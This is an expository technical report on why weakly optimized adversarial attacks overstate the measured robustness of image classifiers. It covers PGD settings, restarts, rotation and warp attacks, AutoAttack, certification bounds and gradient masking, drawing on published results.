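# How weakly optimized attacks inflate measured robustness to unseen threats

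## How a weak attack raises a robustness score

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine learning model give a wrong output. The best-known examples are photographs that a model mislabels after a change too small for a person to notice. To measure how well an image classifier resists such changes, researchers take a set of test images, decide which alterations to allow, and search for an alteration of each image that makes the classifier mislabel it. This search is called the attack. They then report the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly. That share depends on the quality of the attack as well as on the classifier, because if the attack misses a harmful alteration that exists, the image is wrongly counted as robust.

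The allowed alterations of an image $x$ form its perturbation set, $S(x)$. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) sets out the usual definition, in which an altered image belongs to the set if its distance from $x$ is at most some number ε, called the budget. Most researchers measure this distance with an Lp norm. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance over all pixel values, and L1 is the sum of the absolute changes. A common setting for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, is L∞ with ε = 8/255, which lets each pixel value change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Carlini and colleagues concede that Lp distances match real threats poorly, but defend using them because a precise definition makes it possible, at least in principle, to compute robustness.

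The main defence is adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from attacked images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two layers:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\Big]$$

Here $y$ is the correct label, $\theta$ is the network's weights, and $L$ is a loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the inputs the attack produces.

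Training this way exposes a classifier to one kind of attack, but its users will want to know how it handles others. Researchers therefore train without a particular attack and use it only for the test. They do this because a network can overfit to its training attack, and Carlini and colleagues warn that testing with that same attack probably overestimates robustness. But a high score on a held-out attack can result either from a defence that generalizes or from an attack that searches badly.

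### Every attack gives an upper bound

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, the work behind the ImageNet-UA suite of held-out attacks, define robustness as an average of minima. For one perturbation set per image and $n$ test images, the worst-case robust accuracy of a classifier $f$ is

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \min_{x' \in S(x_i)} \mathbf{1}[f(x') = y_i]$$

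The term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the classifier is right and 0 when it is wrong, so an image adds to the total only if the classifier is right on every member of the set. No one can check every member of a set with thousands of dimensions. An attack $a$ returns a single member, $a(x_i)$, and what the researcher reports is the measured robust accuracy:

$$M(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(a(x_i)) = y_i]$$

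$M(a)$ is the value at one member of the perturbation set, and $R$ is the minimum over the whole set, so $M(a) \ge R$ for every attack and the overestimate, $M(a) - R$, is never negative. This requires only that the attack's output lie inside the perturbation set.

Running several attacks and keeping the most harmful result for each image can only tighten the upper bound on robust accuracy. Comparing the attacks' average accuracies is not enough. If two attacks each leave 50% accuracy but break opposite halves of the test set, the true robust accuracy is zero.

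Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that the loss under an attack can only underestimate the worst-case loss, and that testing on more images doesn't reduce this error. In ordinary testing, by contrast, the average loss on fresh data is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss, and more data make it more accurate. They called the gap between the loss under an attack and the worst-case loss the model's "obscurity" to that attack, and it can account for the entire robustness score. For example, a denoising network placed in front of an ImageNet classifier (ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, usually in 1,000 classes) kept 75% accuracy against adversarial images computed for the classifier alone. When Uesato and colleagues attacked the denoiser and classifier as one network, with the same budget,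 accuracy fell to 0%.

Verification methods can sometimes prove that no member of a perturbation set fools the network. This gives a lower bound on $R$, which limits how much an attack can have overestimated it. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports both bounds for a classifier of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The verified lower bound is 93.32%, and the paper's attacks brought the measured robustness down to 93.96%, so they overestimate it by at most 0.64 points. The attack in the classifier's original evaluation had given 96.38%, which is at least 2.4 points too high if all three figures refer to the same test images. Most published scores have only an upper bound. Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that the proofs often work only for networks designed with the proof in mind.

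### Attacks that optimize something other than pixels

Held-out attacks often change an image by other means than adding a small number to each pixel. They warp it, cover it in snow or degrade it the way file compression does. Most of those in this report fit one form:

$$x' = A(x, \delta), \qquad \lVert \delta \rVert_p \le \varepsilon$$

The function $A$ produces the altered image from the original and a list of attack parameters $\delta$. In Kaufmann and colleagues' Snow attack, the parameters are the intensities of individual snowflakes. In their Elastic attack, adapted from earlier work, the parameters are small arrows, one per pixel, and each pixel takes its new colour from where its arrow points. The classic Lp attack is the special case $A(x,\delta) = x + \delta$. The budget ε now limits the parameters rather than the distance between the two images, so values of ε can't be compared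 between attacks.

To search for a harmful $\delta$, the attacker needs to know how the loss responds to each parameter. The chain rule gives the answer as a product:

$$\nabla_{\delta} L = \left(\frac{\partial A}{\partial \delta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{x'} L(f(x'), y)$$

The right-hand factor comes from the classifier and gives the change in loss for a small change in each pixel. The left-hand factor comes from the attack and gives the change in each pixel for a small change in each parameter. For a rotation with a single angle, the gradient is one number. It is the sum, over all pixels, of the pixel's rate of change with the angle times the loss's sensitivity to that pixel.

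For the additive Lp attack, the left-hand factor is the identity matrix and drops out, so only the classifier can make the search fail. For every other attack, the attack function $A$ can also cause failure. For example, if $A$ rounds its parameters to whole numbers, its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so the product is too, even when the classifier's gradient is informative. Several later sections cover gradient obstruction, the conditions under which gradients are missing or misleading.

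### Projected gradient descent and its settings

The standard way to use this gradient is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It is a first-order attack, meaning one that follows the gradient of a loss, and in the form used here it climbs the loss in spite of its name. PGD starts from some $\delta_0$ within the budget, either zero or a random draw. It builds the altered image, runs the classifier on it, computes the loss and obtains the gradient with respect to $\delta$. It then moves $\delta$ a distance η uphill and, if that step has left the budget, returns to the nearest allowed point:

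$$\delta_{k+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(\delta_k + \eta \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\delta} L)\big)$$

Under an L∞ bound, the projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ clips each entry of $\delta$ to the range from −ε to ε. Under an L2 bound, the step follows the gradient instead of its sign, and the projection shrinks the whole vector to length ε. The attack repeats the step and projection a fixed number of times. Each setting in this procedure can keep the search from finding the worst case.

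An attack with too few steps stops while the loss is still rising. Mądry and colleagues attacked their MNIST network with ε = 0.3 and steps of 0.01. The allowed range for each pixel is 0.6 wide, but a pixel can move at most 0.4 in 40 steps, so one that starts at one end cannot reach the other. With 100 steps it can, and measured accuracy fell from 93.2% to 91.8%. On CIFAR-10, increasing the steps from 7 to 20 lowered it from 50.0% to 45.8%.

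Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) found a much larger drop in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, which tested a method that trains a network to give similar outputs for clean and attacked versions of an image. The method's inventors had claimed 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet against attacks with an L∞ budget of 16/255. Raising the number of attack steps from the default 20 to 100 cut this significantly, and running the attack for up to 1,000 steps reduced accuracy to 0.6%. The inventors replied that their figure came from networks they had not released, so the stronger attack may not account for the whole difference.

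**Step size.** An attack can miss high-loss inputs if its steps are too small to reach them or so large that they skip over narrow peaks in the loss. More iterations do not fix a badly chosen step size. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size the loss usually levels off after a few iterations, so the iteration count is a misleading sign of an attack's strength. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018), Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues varied the number of steps, the step size and the number of restarts on 1,000 MNIST images. Each restart runs the attack again on the same image from a new random starting point, and the best result is kept. The first column below uses 40 steps of size 2.55 on a scale from 0 to 255, and the other two use 200 steps of size 50.

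| Training method | 40 small steps, one run | 200 large steps, one run | 200 large steps, 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Adversarial training with logit pairing | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |

Logit squeezing penalizes a network for large raw class scores, or logits. Nearly all of the high robustness score it gets under the weakest attack is overestimate. The last two rows may matter more to anyone comparing methods, because they show that a weak attack can also get the ranking wrong. Logit pairing scores 1.4 points above plain adversarial training under the weakest attack but 2.3 points below it under the strongest. The order changes because a weak attack does not raise all scores by the same amount.

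**Choice of loss.** Whether a label is wrong is a yes-or-no outcome with no useful gradient, so an attacker has to maximize a smoother quantity instead. This is usually cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives the correct class. Its gradient shrinks as $p_y$ approaches 1, and in computer arithmetic it can become exactly zero. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant can cause this without changing any of the network's decisions. On one CIFAR-10 network with 81.3% clean accuracy, Croce and Hein's cross-entropy attack reduced accuracy only to 79.67%, while an attack with a different loss reduced it to 41.16%.

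An alternative is the margin loss, the highest wrong logit minus the correct one, which is positive exactly when the classifier errs. Croce and Hein went further and divided the margin by another difference of logits:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Rescaling the logits leaves this "difference of logits ratio" unchanged. No loss wins everywhere, though. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that the margin loss is the most reliable on average and still does worse than cross-entropy on some networks. Switching from cross-entropy to one of the other losses within a single run gave lower accuracy than either loss alone.

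**Choice of target class.** An untargeted attack pushes the image away from its correct class. A targeted one pushes it towards a particular wrong class, and the attacker can repeat the run for several targets and keep any success. An untargeted attack could in principle find the same errors, but targeted runs search in different directions and often find more. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, Croce and Hein got lower accuracy from nine targeted runs than from five untargeted ones in 35 of 36 comparisons, once by more than 12 points. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) built its MultiTargeted attack on the same idea. Trying several targets strengthens the search, but an evaluation that allows the attacker only one random target per image is a different and easier test for the defence, as Engstrom and colleagues pointed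 out.

### What restarts can and cannot repair

Suppose that a test set has 1,000 images. The classifier is truly robust on 300 of them, and each run of an attack breaks each of the other 700 with probability 0.2. After $r$ runs the expected measured accuracy is

$$M(r) = 0.30 + 0.70 \times 0.8^{\,r}$$

One run breaks about 140 of the 1,000 images, so the researcher reports 86% robustness. After ten runs, about 75 vulnerable images remain unbroken, and the score is about 37.5%. After fifty runs, the score is about 30%, which is the correct value. The overestimate falls from 56 points to almost zero with no change to the classifier.

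The formula assumes that every vulnerable image has the same chance of breaking and that runs are independent. Real attacks may not meet these assumptions. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss from 10,000 runs on single MNIST images and found that, for some images, only a good starting point led to a high loss. Fifty restarts will rarely break an image that breaks once in a thousand runs.

Worse, some inputs may not break under any number of restarts. Suppose the example is changed so that 350 of the 700 vulnerable images are out of the attack's reach, because the gradient is zero wherever the search begins, and the other 350 each break with probability 0.4 per run. One run again breaks about 140 images and gives a score of 86%. Ten runs give about 65.2% and fifty give 65.0%. The curve flattens sooner than before, which looks like convergence, but it flattens 35 points above the true score.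 Restarts can make up for an unlucky starting point but not for a fault that all the runs share, and a flat curve doesn't rule out such a fault.

### Why held-out scores are especially exposed

Researchers have usually studied the attack used in training for years. Mądry and colleagues published their networks as a public challenge, and other groups competed to lower the scores. Gowal and colleagues lowered the MNIST network's score to 88.36% and the CIFAR-10 network's to 44.03%. Croce and Hein, with a different set of attacks, got 88.50% and 44.04%. This close agreement doesn't establish the true minimum scores, but it makes it less likely that they are much lower. As further evidence, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 starting points on individual images and found that the final losses were close together, without outliers. Uesato and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained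 network with a method that estimates slopes from finite changes instead of using the gradient. PGD failed and this method succeeded on only 0.2% of images.

All of that evidence concerns additive changes under an L∞ bound. A new attack uses PGD's name and often its default settings, but little of the evidence for those settings applies to it. A step size that suits pixel values has no obvious equivalent for an angle or a snowflake, and the left-hand factor in the chain rule gives the loss a shape that nobody has explored. Carlini and colleagues point out that people have tuned existing attacks only against existing defences, so the settings may fail on a new defence. A held-out attack is often new as well. They advise trying any new attack first on models known to be weak, since it is easy to design one that never works.

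Averaging over many held-out attacks does not help either. ImageNet-UA's main score, UA2, is the mean accuracy over eight attacks. Weak optimization can only raise the measured accuracy for each attack, so the errors do not cancel in the mean as random errors partly would. UA2 is therefore too high by the average of the eight overestimates.

### AutoAttack and the missing counterpart

Croce and Hein's AutoAttack has been a standard remedy for Lp distances since 2020. It is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning, and it counts an image as broken if any of the four succeeds. Two are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), one with cross-entropy and one with a targeted form of the DLR loss, aimed at nine classes in turn. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradient.

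APGD replaces the fixed step size with a rule, so the user chooses only the number of iterations. The step size starts at 2ε, the full width of the allowed range. The algorithm checks its progress at set points, which for the standard 100 iterations come after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous checkpoint raised the loss, or if the step size was not halved at the previous checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, the search resumes from the best point found so far. The large early steps explore the perturbation set before smaller ones refine the best candidate.

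Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, on 49 deterministic classifiers from published defence papers. It gave a lower accuracy than the papers had reported in every case but one, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 in 8. In the exception, AutoAttack's accuracy was 0.03 points higher than that of the original evaluation, which had used 180 restarts of 200 iterations. Three of the four attacks did badly on at least one network when used alone. Compared with the best of the four on the same network, APGD with cross-entropy left accuracy up to 89 points higher, Square Attack up to 70 and FAB up to 59. The targeted DLR version of APGD was always within 12 points of the best. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimal test, not as the strongest possible attack.

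Most non-Lp families have no attack with a record comparable to AutoAttack's. Kaufmann and colleagues observe that existing robustness measures, including AutoAttack, apply almost exclusively to Lp balls. The obstacle is partly technical, because FAB minimizes an Lp norm of the change to the image and Square Attack makes its random moves within an Lp ball around the image. The APGD rule needs only a loss, a gradient and a projection, so one could run it on snowflake intensities, but its 2ε starting step and 75% threshold would be untested there. AutoAttack became trusted by lowering dozens of published scores on the same few perturbation sets. Such a test requires many groups to have published scores for the same attack, and those scores usually don't exist for a warp or snow effect that one group designed and few others have run.

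## Rotations, translations and warps: gradient search against exhaustive search (2017 to 2021)

For most attacks nobody knows the worst case, so nobody can measure how far a gradient search falls short of it. Rotations and shifts are nearly an exception, because they have so few attack parameters that a researcher can try hundreds of settings on every image and compare the result with what PGD finds. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) made this comparison on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For one network, the gradient search overestimated robustness by at least 80 percentage points.

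### Three parameters and three ways to search them

The attack rotates an image about its centre by an angle θ and then shifts it by δu pixels horizontally and δv vertically. A pixel at position (u, v) moves to

$$\big(u\cos\theta - v\sin\theta + \delta u,\;\; u\sin\theta + v\cos\theta + \delta v\big)$$

The attack can rotate an image by up to 30° in either direction and shift it by roughly 10% of its size, or 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 on ImageNet. Rotated or shifted pixels usually land between grid positions, so the attack uses bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the four nearest pixels. This gives the loss a gradient with respect to the rotation angle and the horizontal and vertical shifts, so PGD can optimize all three.

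Engstrom and colleagues searched this space in three ways. The gradient search starts at a random setting and takes 200 steps, each 0.01 times the parameter's range. These steps are enough to cross the whole range twice, so their number doesn't limit the search. "Worst-of-k" tries k random settings, here 10, and keeps the most harmful one. The grid search tries every combination of 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles, 775 settings in all. One of these is the unaltered image, so accuracy under the grid search can never exceed clean accuracy.

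The table shows accuracy after each search and, for comparison, after a single random transformation. "Augmented" networks were trained on images with random rotations and shifts drawn from the attack's range.

| Classifier | Clean | One random draw | Gradient search | Worst of 10 draws | Grid of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.31% | 94.23% | 79.84% | 73.32% | 26.02% |
| MNIST, L∞-trained | 98.65% | 88.02% | 81.23% | 51.18% | 1.20% |
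| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.62% | 60.93% | 62.69% | 20.13% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞-trained | 80.21% | 58.33% | 33.24% | 19.38% | 6.02% |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | 90.02% | 90.92% | 85.92% | 79.92% | 58.92% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 75.96% | 63.39% | 63.12% | 47.83% | 31.42% |
| ImageNet, augmented | 65.96% | 68.60% | 66.05% | 50.62% | 32.90% |

Ten random guesses lower accuracy more than 200 gradient steps in every row. In the last row, accuracy is slightly higher after the gradient search than on the unmodified images.

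Rotations and shifts are held-out attacks for the L∞-trained networks, so they test whether L∞ training helps against attacks it didn't cover. On MNIST, the L∞-trained network scores 1.4 points above the ordinary one under gradient search but 24.8 points below it under grid search. On CIFAR-10, it scores more than 29 points below the ordinary network under gradient search but 3.2 points above it under grid search. Gradient search gives the wrong ranking on both datasets, and no fixed correction could repair this, because the error favours the L∞-trained network on MNIST and the ordinary network on CIFAR-10.

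### What random draws can find

Worst-of-k is simple enough to analyse exactly. If a fraction $p_i$ of all allowed transformations fools the classifier on image $i$, the expected accuracy after $k$ draws is

$$M_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)^k$$

The draws are independent by design, but restarts of a gradient attack may not be. The fraction of transformations that are harmful varies greatly between images. If it were the same for every image, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy of 60.93% after one draw would fall to 0.7% after ten, but the measured figure is 20.13%. Engstrom and colleagues found that most images have only a few harmful grid points, while for a significant minority at least 20% of the grid is harmful. Ten draws break an image in that minority with probability at least 0.89. If only 1% of the transformations are harmful, ten draws succeed less than 10% of the time,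 and a 95% chance of success requires about 300.

Worst-of-10 is therefore a quick check on a gradient attack but a poor estimate of the worst case. It leaves the L∞-trained MNIST network with 51.18% accuracy, while grid search lowers it to 1.20%. Worst-of-10 was still useful for training. Grid search would have made training take at least 100 times as long, so Engstrom and colleagues trained on the most harmful of ten random transformations of each image, which took about six times the usual computation. On ImageNet, this raised accuracy under grid search to 52.76%, compared with 32.90% for plain augmentation.

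### Why the gradient search fails

To find out why gradient search did worse than exhaustive search, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss of individual images against the angle and the horizontal shift. The surfaces have many local maxima with low loss, where gradient ascent will stop. The MNIST surfaces have fewer of these maxima but large flat regions, where the gradient gives almost no direction. On ImageNet, the angles that fool a classifier often form several separate intervals.

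Interpolation is one reason to expect a bumpy loss surface. The slope of an interpolated pixel depends only on the four source pixels around it. A 30° rotation moves a pixel at the middle of a CIFAR-10 image's edge by about 8 pixels, so it passes through many sets of four neighbours, and the slope can change each time the set changes. The gradient at 0° therefore gives little information about the loss at 20°.

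Engstrom and colleagues suggest that having few parameters makes gradient search more likely to get stuck at a local maximum. At a low peak in one dimension, moving either left or right lowers the loss. With thousands of parameters, it is more likely that some direction still raises it. This argument is a heuristic, not a proof. It would apply equally to attacks on the pose of a 3D object, which also have only a handful of parameters.

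However, low peaks do not fully explain the CIFAR-10 result. The ordinary network keeps 60.93% accuracy after one random draw and 62.69% after 200 gradient steps from a random start. Even a low peak has a higher loss than the starting point, so the gradient steps should have improved on the random draw. Some of the shortfall may come from how the search was set up rather than the shape of the loss. The comparison with worst-of-10 is also uneven, because the gradient search had only one starting point per image, while worst-of-10 had ten draws. An attack that ran from ten random starts and kept the best point it visited, including the starts, would do at least as well as ten draws from the same distribution.

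### Warps with thousands of parameters

A rotation moves every pixel according to one rule. A flow field gives each pixel its own arrow, so the attack has two parameters per pixel: 2,048 for a CIFAR-10 image and 178,802 for a 299 × 299 one. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, introduced an attack of this kind, stAdv. It looks for the flow $f$ that minimizes

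$$\mathcal{L}_{adv}(x,f) + \tau\,\mathcal{L}_{flow}(f)$$

The first term falls as the network's prediction moves towards a chosen wrong class. The second adds up the differences between neighbouring arrows, so it penalizes jagged warps but not uniform shifts. The weight τ sets the balance between them. Xiao and colleagues minimized the sum with L-BFGS, a solver that estimates the curvature of the objective as well as its slope.

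stAdv succeeded 98.8% to 100% of the time against ordinary MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, and 28% to 50% of the time against networks adversarially trained on L∞ attacks. The adversarially trained networks had not trained on warps, which did far more damage than the kind of pixel attacks they had trained on. Against one PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, the strongest multi-step pixel attack in the comparison succeeded 21.4% of the time, while stAdv succeeded 49.2% of the time.

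stAdv's failures are harder to interpret because it penalizes warping instead of setting a hard limit on it, so there is no fixed perturbation set and no worst-case accuracy to compare with. When stAdv fails on an image, the cause may be the classifier, the solver or the penalty weight τ. Xiao and colleagues set τ to 0.05 in their main experiments. When they later searched for the best τ for each image, 0.05 was the highest value in the range, and so penalized warping most.

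Their test of a simple defence is easier to interpret. Blurring stAdv images with a 3 × 3 filter after they were generated restored accuracy to between 45% and 80%, depending on the network. When they reran the attack with the filter inside the network, it succeeded nearly every time, so almost all of the defence's apparent benefit came from testing it against an attack that didn't account for the filter.

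The Elastic attack again has a hard budget. In the version from *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), PGD optimizes a field of arrows $W$, with each component at most ε. The attack then smooths $W$ with a Gaussian kernel (standard deviation 3 pixels) and warps the image with the result. On a 224 × 224 image, $W$ has 100,352 parameters, but far fewer can vary independently because smoothing makes neighbouring arrows depend on each other.

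Kang and colleagues ran Elastic for 100 steps in evaluation and their other attacks for 50, because Elastic is harder to optimize. They said they were "not confident" that the extra steps had fully solved this problem. They also aimed each attack at a single random wrong class, which makes the test easier for the classifier.

Flow attacks may also miss some kinds of warp. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports that stAdv tends to shuffle pixels locally, especially where colours change sharply, whatever the value of τ, and concludes that such attacks mainly test local weaknesses. A flow field with a large enough budget can represent a rotation, but a search that settles on local shuffling won't find it. A low success rate for stAdv is therefore no evidence that a network withstands rotations.

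### A disagreement about first-order attacks

Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Joint Adversarial Training*, disagreed with Engstrom and colleagues about gradient search and called it "fairly effective" for spatial attacks. They wanted a warp attack fast enough to use in training, so they ran PGD on a flow field that could move each pixel by at most 0.3 pixels, about 1% of a CIFAR-10 image's width. Each step rescales the gradient of every pixel's displacement to the same length, just as ordinary PGD takes the sign of each pixel's gradient. After 20 steps, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 95.6% to 0.1% for an ordinary network, and from 85.7% to 45.6% for one adversarially trained on pixel attacks.

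The results disagree partly because the baselines differ. Zhang and Wang compared accuracy under attack with clean accuracy, whereas Engstrom and colleagues compared it with accuracy under grid search. By Zhang and Wang's measure, the 2017 gradient search also worked well on the L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network, where it removed 47 points of accuracy, more than the 40 points that Zhang and Wang's own attack removed from a similarly trained network. Only the grid search showed that an attack could remove another 27 points. Nobody can run a grid search over 2,048 parameters, since even two values for each would give $2^{2048}$ combinations.

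The baseline can't explain the result for the ordinary network, though. An accuracy of 0.1% can be at most 0.1 points above the true value, which shows that the attack was strong without an exhaustive search. On a comparable network, the three-parameter gradient search left accuracy at 62.69% when it could have been reduced to 2.80%.

The remaining possible explanations are the number of parameters and the budget, both of which differ between the two attacks. A displacement of 0.3 pixels never leaves the four interpolation cells around its starting point, so the local gradient stays informative across most of the perturbation set. Even a 1° rotation moves the corners of a CIFAR-10 image further than that. Neither paper varied the number of parameters at a fixed budget, so their results cannot separate the two explanations.

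The number of parameters and the distance from the original image probably work together. A warp can combine thousands of tiny displacements into a harmful change very close to the original image, where the gradient is a good guide. Small rotations do much less harm than large ones. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) measured 65.4% accuracy for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network attacked with rotations of up to 10°, and 21.4% with rotations of up to 30°. Many of the harmful rotations are far from the original image, and a gradient search has to cross bumps in the loss to reach them.

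An attack with many parameters can still be hard to optimize. *Fast Geometrically-Perturbed Adversarial Faces* (2018) describes the cost function for a full flow field as highly non-convex and criticizes stAdv for needing a computationally intensive solver. Kang and colleagues' doubts about Elastic also suggest this difficulty, since they allowed ε up to 16 pixels.

Defended networks are harder to search, and theirs are the held-out scores people report. If a defence removes the harmful warps closest to the image, the search has to go further, so its success against ordinary networks is weaker evidence that it will work. The 45.6% for the pixel-trained network was not checked with an exhaustive search. Zhang and Wang's own results give some reason to doubt that 20 steps are enough. For their jointly trained CIFAR-10 network, raising the pixel attack from 20 to 100 steps lowered accuracy from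 64.0% to 52.7%. They report 68.0% for the same network under the 20-step spatial attack but give no 100-step figure.

### Certificates as lower bounds

Grid search is also an attack, so the accuracy it measures is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Its angles are 2° apart, and its shifts on CIFAR-10 are 1.5 pixels apart, so it misses any harmful setting between grid points. This hardly matters for a network that keeps 2.80% accuracy, but it could for the augmented network that keeps 58.92%. If the attacker can shift images only by whole pixels, the set of perturbations is finite, and checking all of them gives the exact robust accuracy. A finite grid can't check every setting when angles and shifts are continuous.

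Unlike a grid search, a certificate gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. A certificate is a proof that no allowed transformation changes the label the classifier gives an image. If $C$ is the share of test images that are both correctly classified and certified, the attack overestimates robust accuracy by at most $M(a) - C$.

Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, built a system called DeepG that computes certificates for rotation, shifting, scaling, shearing and changes of brightness and contrast. It treats each pixel's value as a function of the transformation parameters and encloses that function between two linear bounds. The lower bound takes three steps:

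1. DeepG samples some parameter values and fits the closest linear function that stays below the pixel's value at all of them. Between the samples, the function may still rise above the true value.
2. It estimates the largest such violation. Since the pixel's value can change only so fast, its value at the centre of an interval limits its values everywhere in that interval. DeepG keeps splitting the interval with the worst limit until the true maximum can exceed the estimate by no more than a set tolerance.
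3. It lowers the linear function by that estimate plus the tolerance, so that the bound holds at every parameter value.

In DeepG's worked example, a pixel in a digit that rotates by between 0 and π/4 gets the initial lower bound 1.07 − 0.9φ, where φ is the angle in radians. The estimated violation is 0.08 and the tolerance is 0.02, so the true maximum violation is at most 0.10. DeepG subtracts 0.10 to get the final bound 0.97 − 0.9φ. It computes an upper bound in the same way and passes the enclosed region to a verifier, which tries to prove that the network labels every image in it correctly. The region also contains images that no rotation produces, so the proof can fail even when no harmful rotation exists, and $C$ can therefore be too low.

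Li and colleagues used a statistical method, transformation-specific smoothing. Their smoothed classifier applies many random transformations to an image, runs a network on each result and chooses the class with the highest average probability. If that class leads by enough, a limited further transformation cannot change the prediction. Two interpolated rotations in a row do not exactly equal a single one, so for rotation Li and colleagues also bound the interpolation error between sampled angles. The guarantee allows a 0.1% chance of error.

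They then attacked the same smoothed classifiers over the same ranges. For ImageNet rotations of up to 30°, they certified 30.4% of 500 test images, and 37.8% were still classified correctly under their strongest attacks. The worst-case accuracy on those images lies between the two figures, so the attacks overestimate it by at most 7.4 points. For CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10°, the bounds are 70.6% and 76.4%.

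A gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy can come from a weak attack or an imprecise verifier. In 2019, Balunović and colleagues' attack on an MNIST network found no harmful rotation within 30°, but their verifier, DeepG, could certify only 87.8% of the correctly classified images. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) describes a method that uses several linear pieces per bound and certified 91 of 98 such images. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) closed the gap in *Certified geometric robustness* by certifying all 98.

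Most of that gain came from verifying the rotation in intervals of 1° instead of 6°. DeepG also reaches 98 with the finer intervals, but it takes 211 seconds per image, while Cohen and colleagues' version for graphics processors takes 0.4. In this case, the attack's score was accurate and the earlier certificate was too weak. On CIFAR-10, with rotations of up to 10°, the published percentages correspond to 74 correctly classified images. The 2019 attack broke 8 of them, and both verifiers certified 65 with the finer bounds, leaving one undecided.

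A weak verifier can mislead as badly as a weak attack. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) introduced a verifier fast enough to use in training networks to be certifiable. Cohen and colleagues report that it certified at most 23% of the 100 test images on the CIFAR-10 network just described, which had no such training, while they certified 65%.

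Certification also lowers accuracy or limits scale. The smoothed ImageNet classifier gets 46.2% of unaltered images right, compared with 74.4% for an ordinary network. Cohen and colleagues, who used no smoothing or special training, certified 18% of images on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, for rotations of up to 5°. DeepG, transformation-specific smoothing and Cohen and colleagues' method all rely on the transformation having few parameters, as grid search does. None of them gives a lower bound for a flow field with thousands of arrows, so scores under stAdv, Elastic and Zhang and Wang's attack remain upper bounds, and nobody has measured their error with these methods.

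## Models that hide their gradients from attacks they were not trained on (2017 to 2020)

Gradient search did badly on rotations largely because a rotation creates a bumpy loss surface. An attack that adds a small change to each pixel avoids that problem, but the classifier itself can still obstruct the gradient, which researchers call gradient masking. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, describes it as denying the attacker a useful gradient without securing the decision boundary, the set of points where the classifier's label changes. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) still lists masking among the most common reasons why defences appear effective at first but are later broken.

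A network can learn to mask its gradient during training, or its designers can build in an operation that masks it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) called masking that follows from a defence's design "obfuscated gradients". They examined nine defences from the machine learning conference ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially, without exceeding the budgets in the original papers. They sorted the causes into shattered gradients, stochastic gradients, and vanishing or exploding gradients.

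### Shattered gradients

A shattered gradient is missing or incorrect, for example because the defence contains a step function or causes numerical errors. Thermometer encoding, one of the nine defences, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. Each entry is 1 if the pixel value exceeds that entry's level. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the value to 0.69 leaves the encoding unchanged and raising it to 0.71 changes one more entry to 1, but the derivative is zero at all three values.

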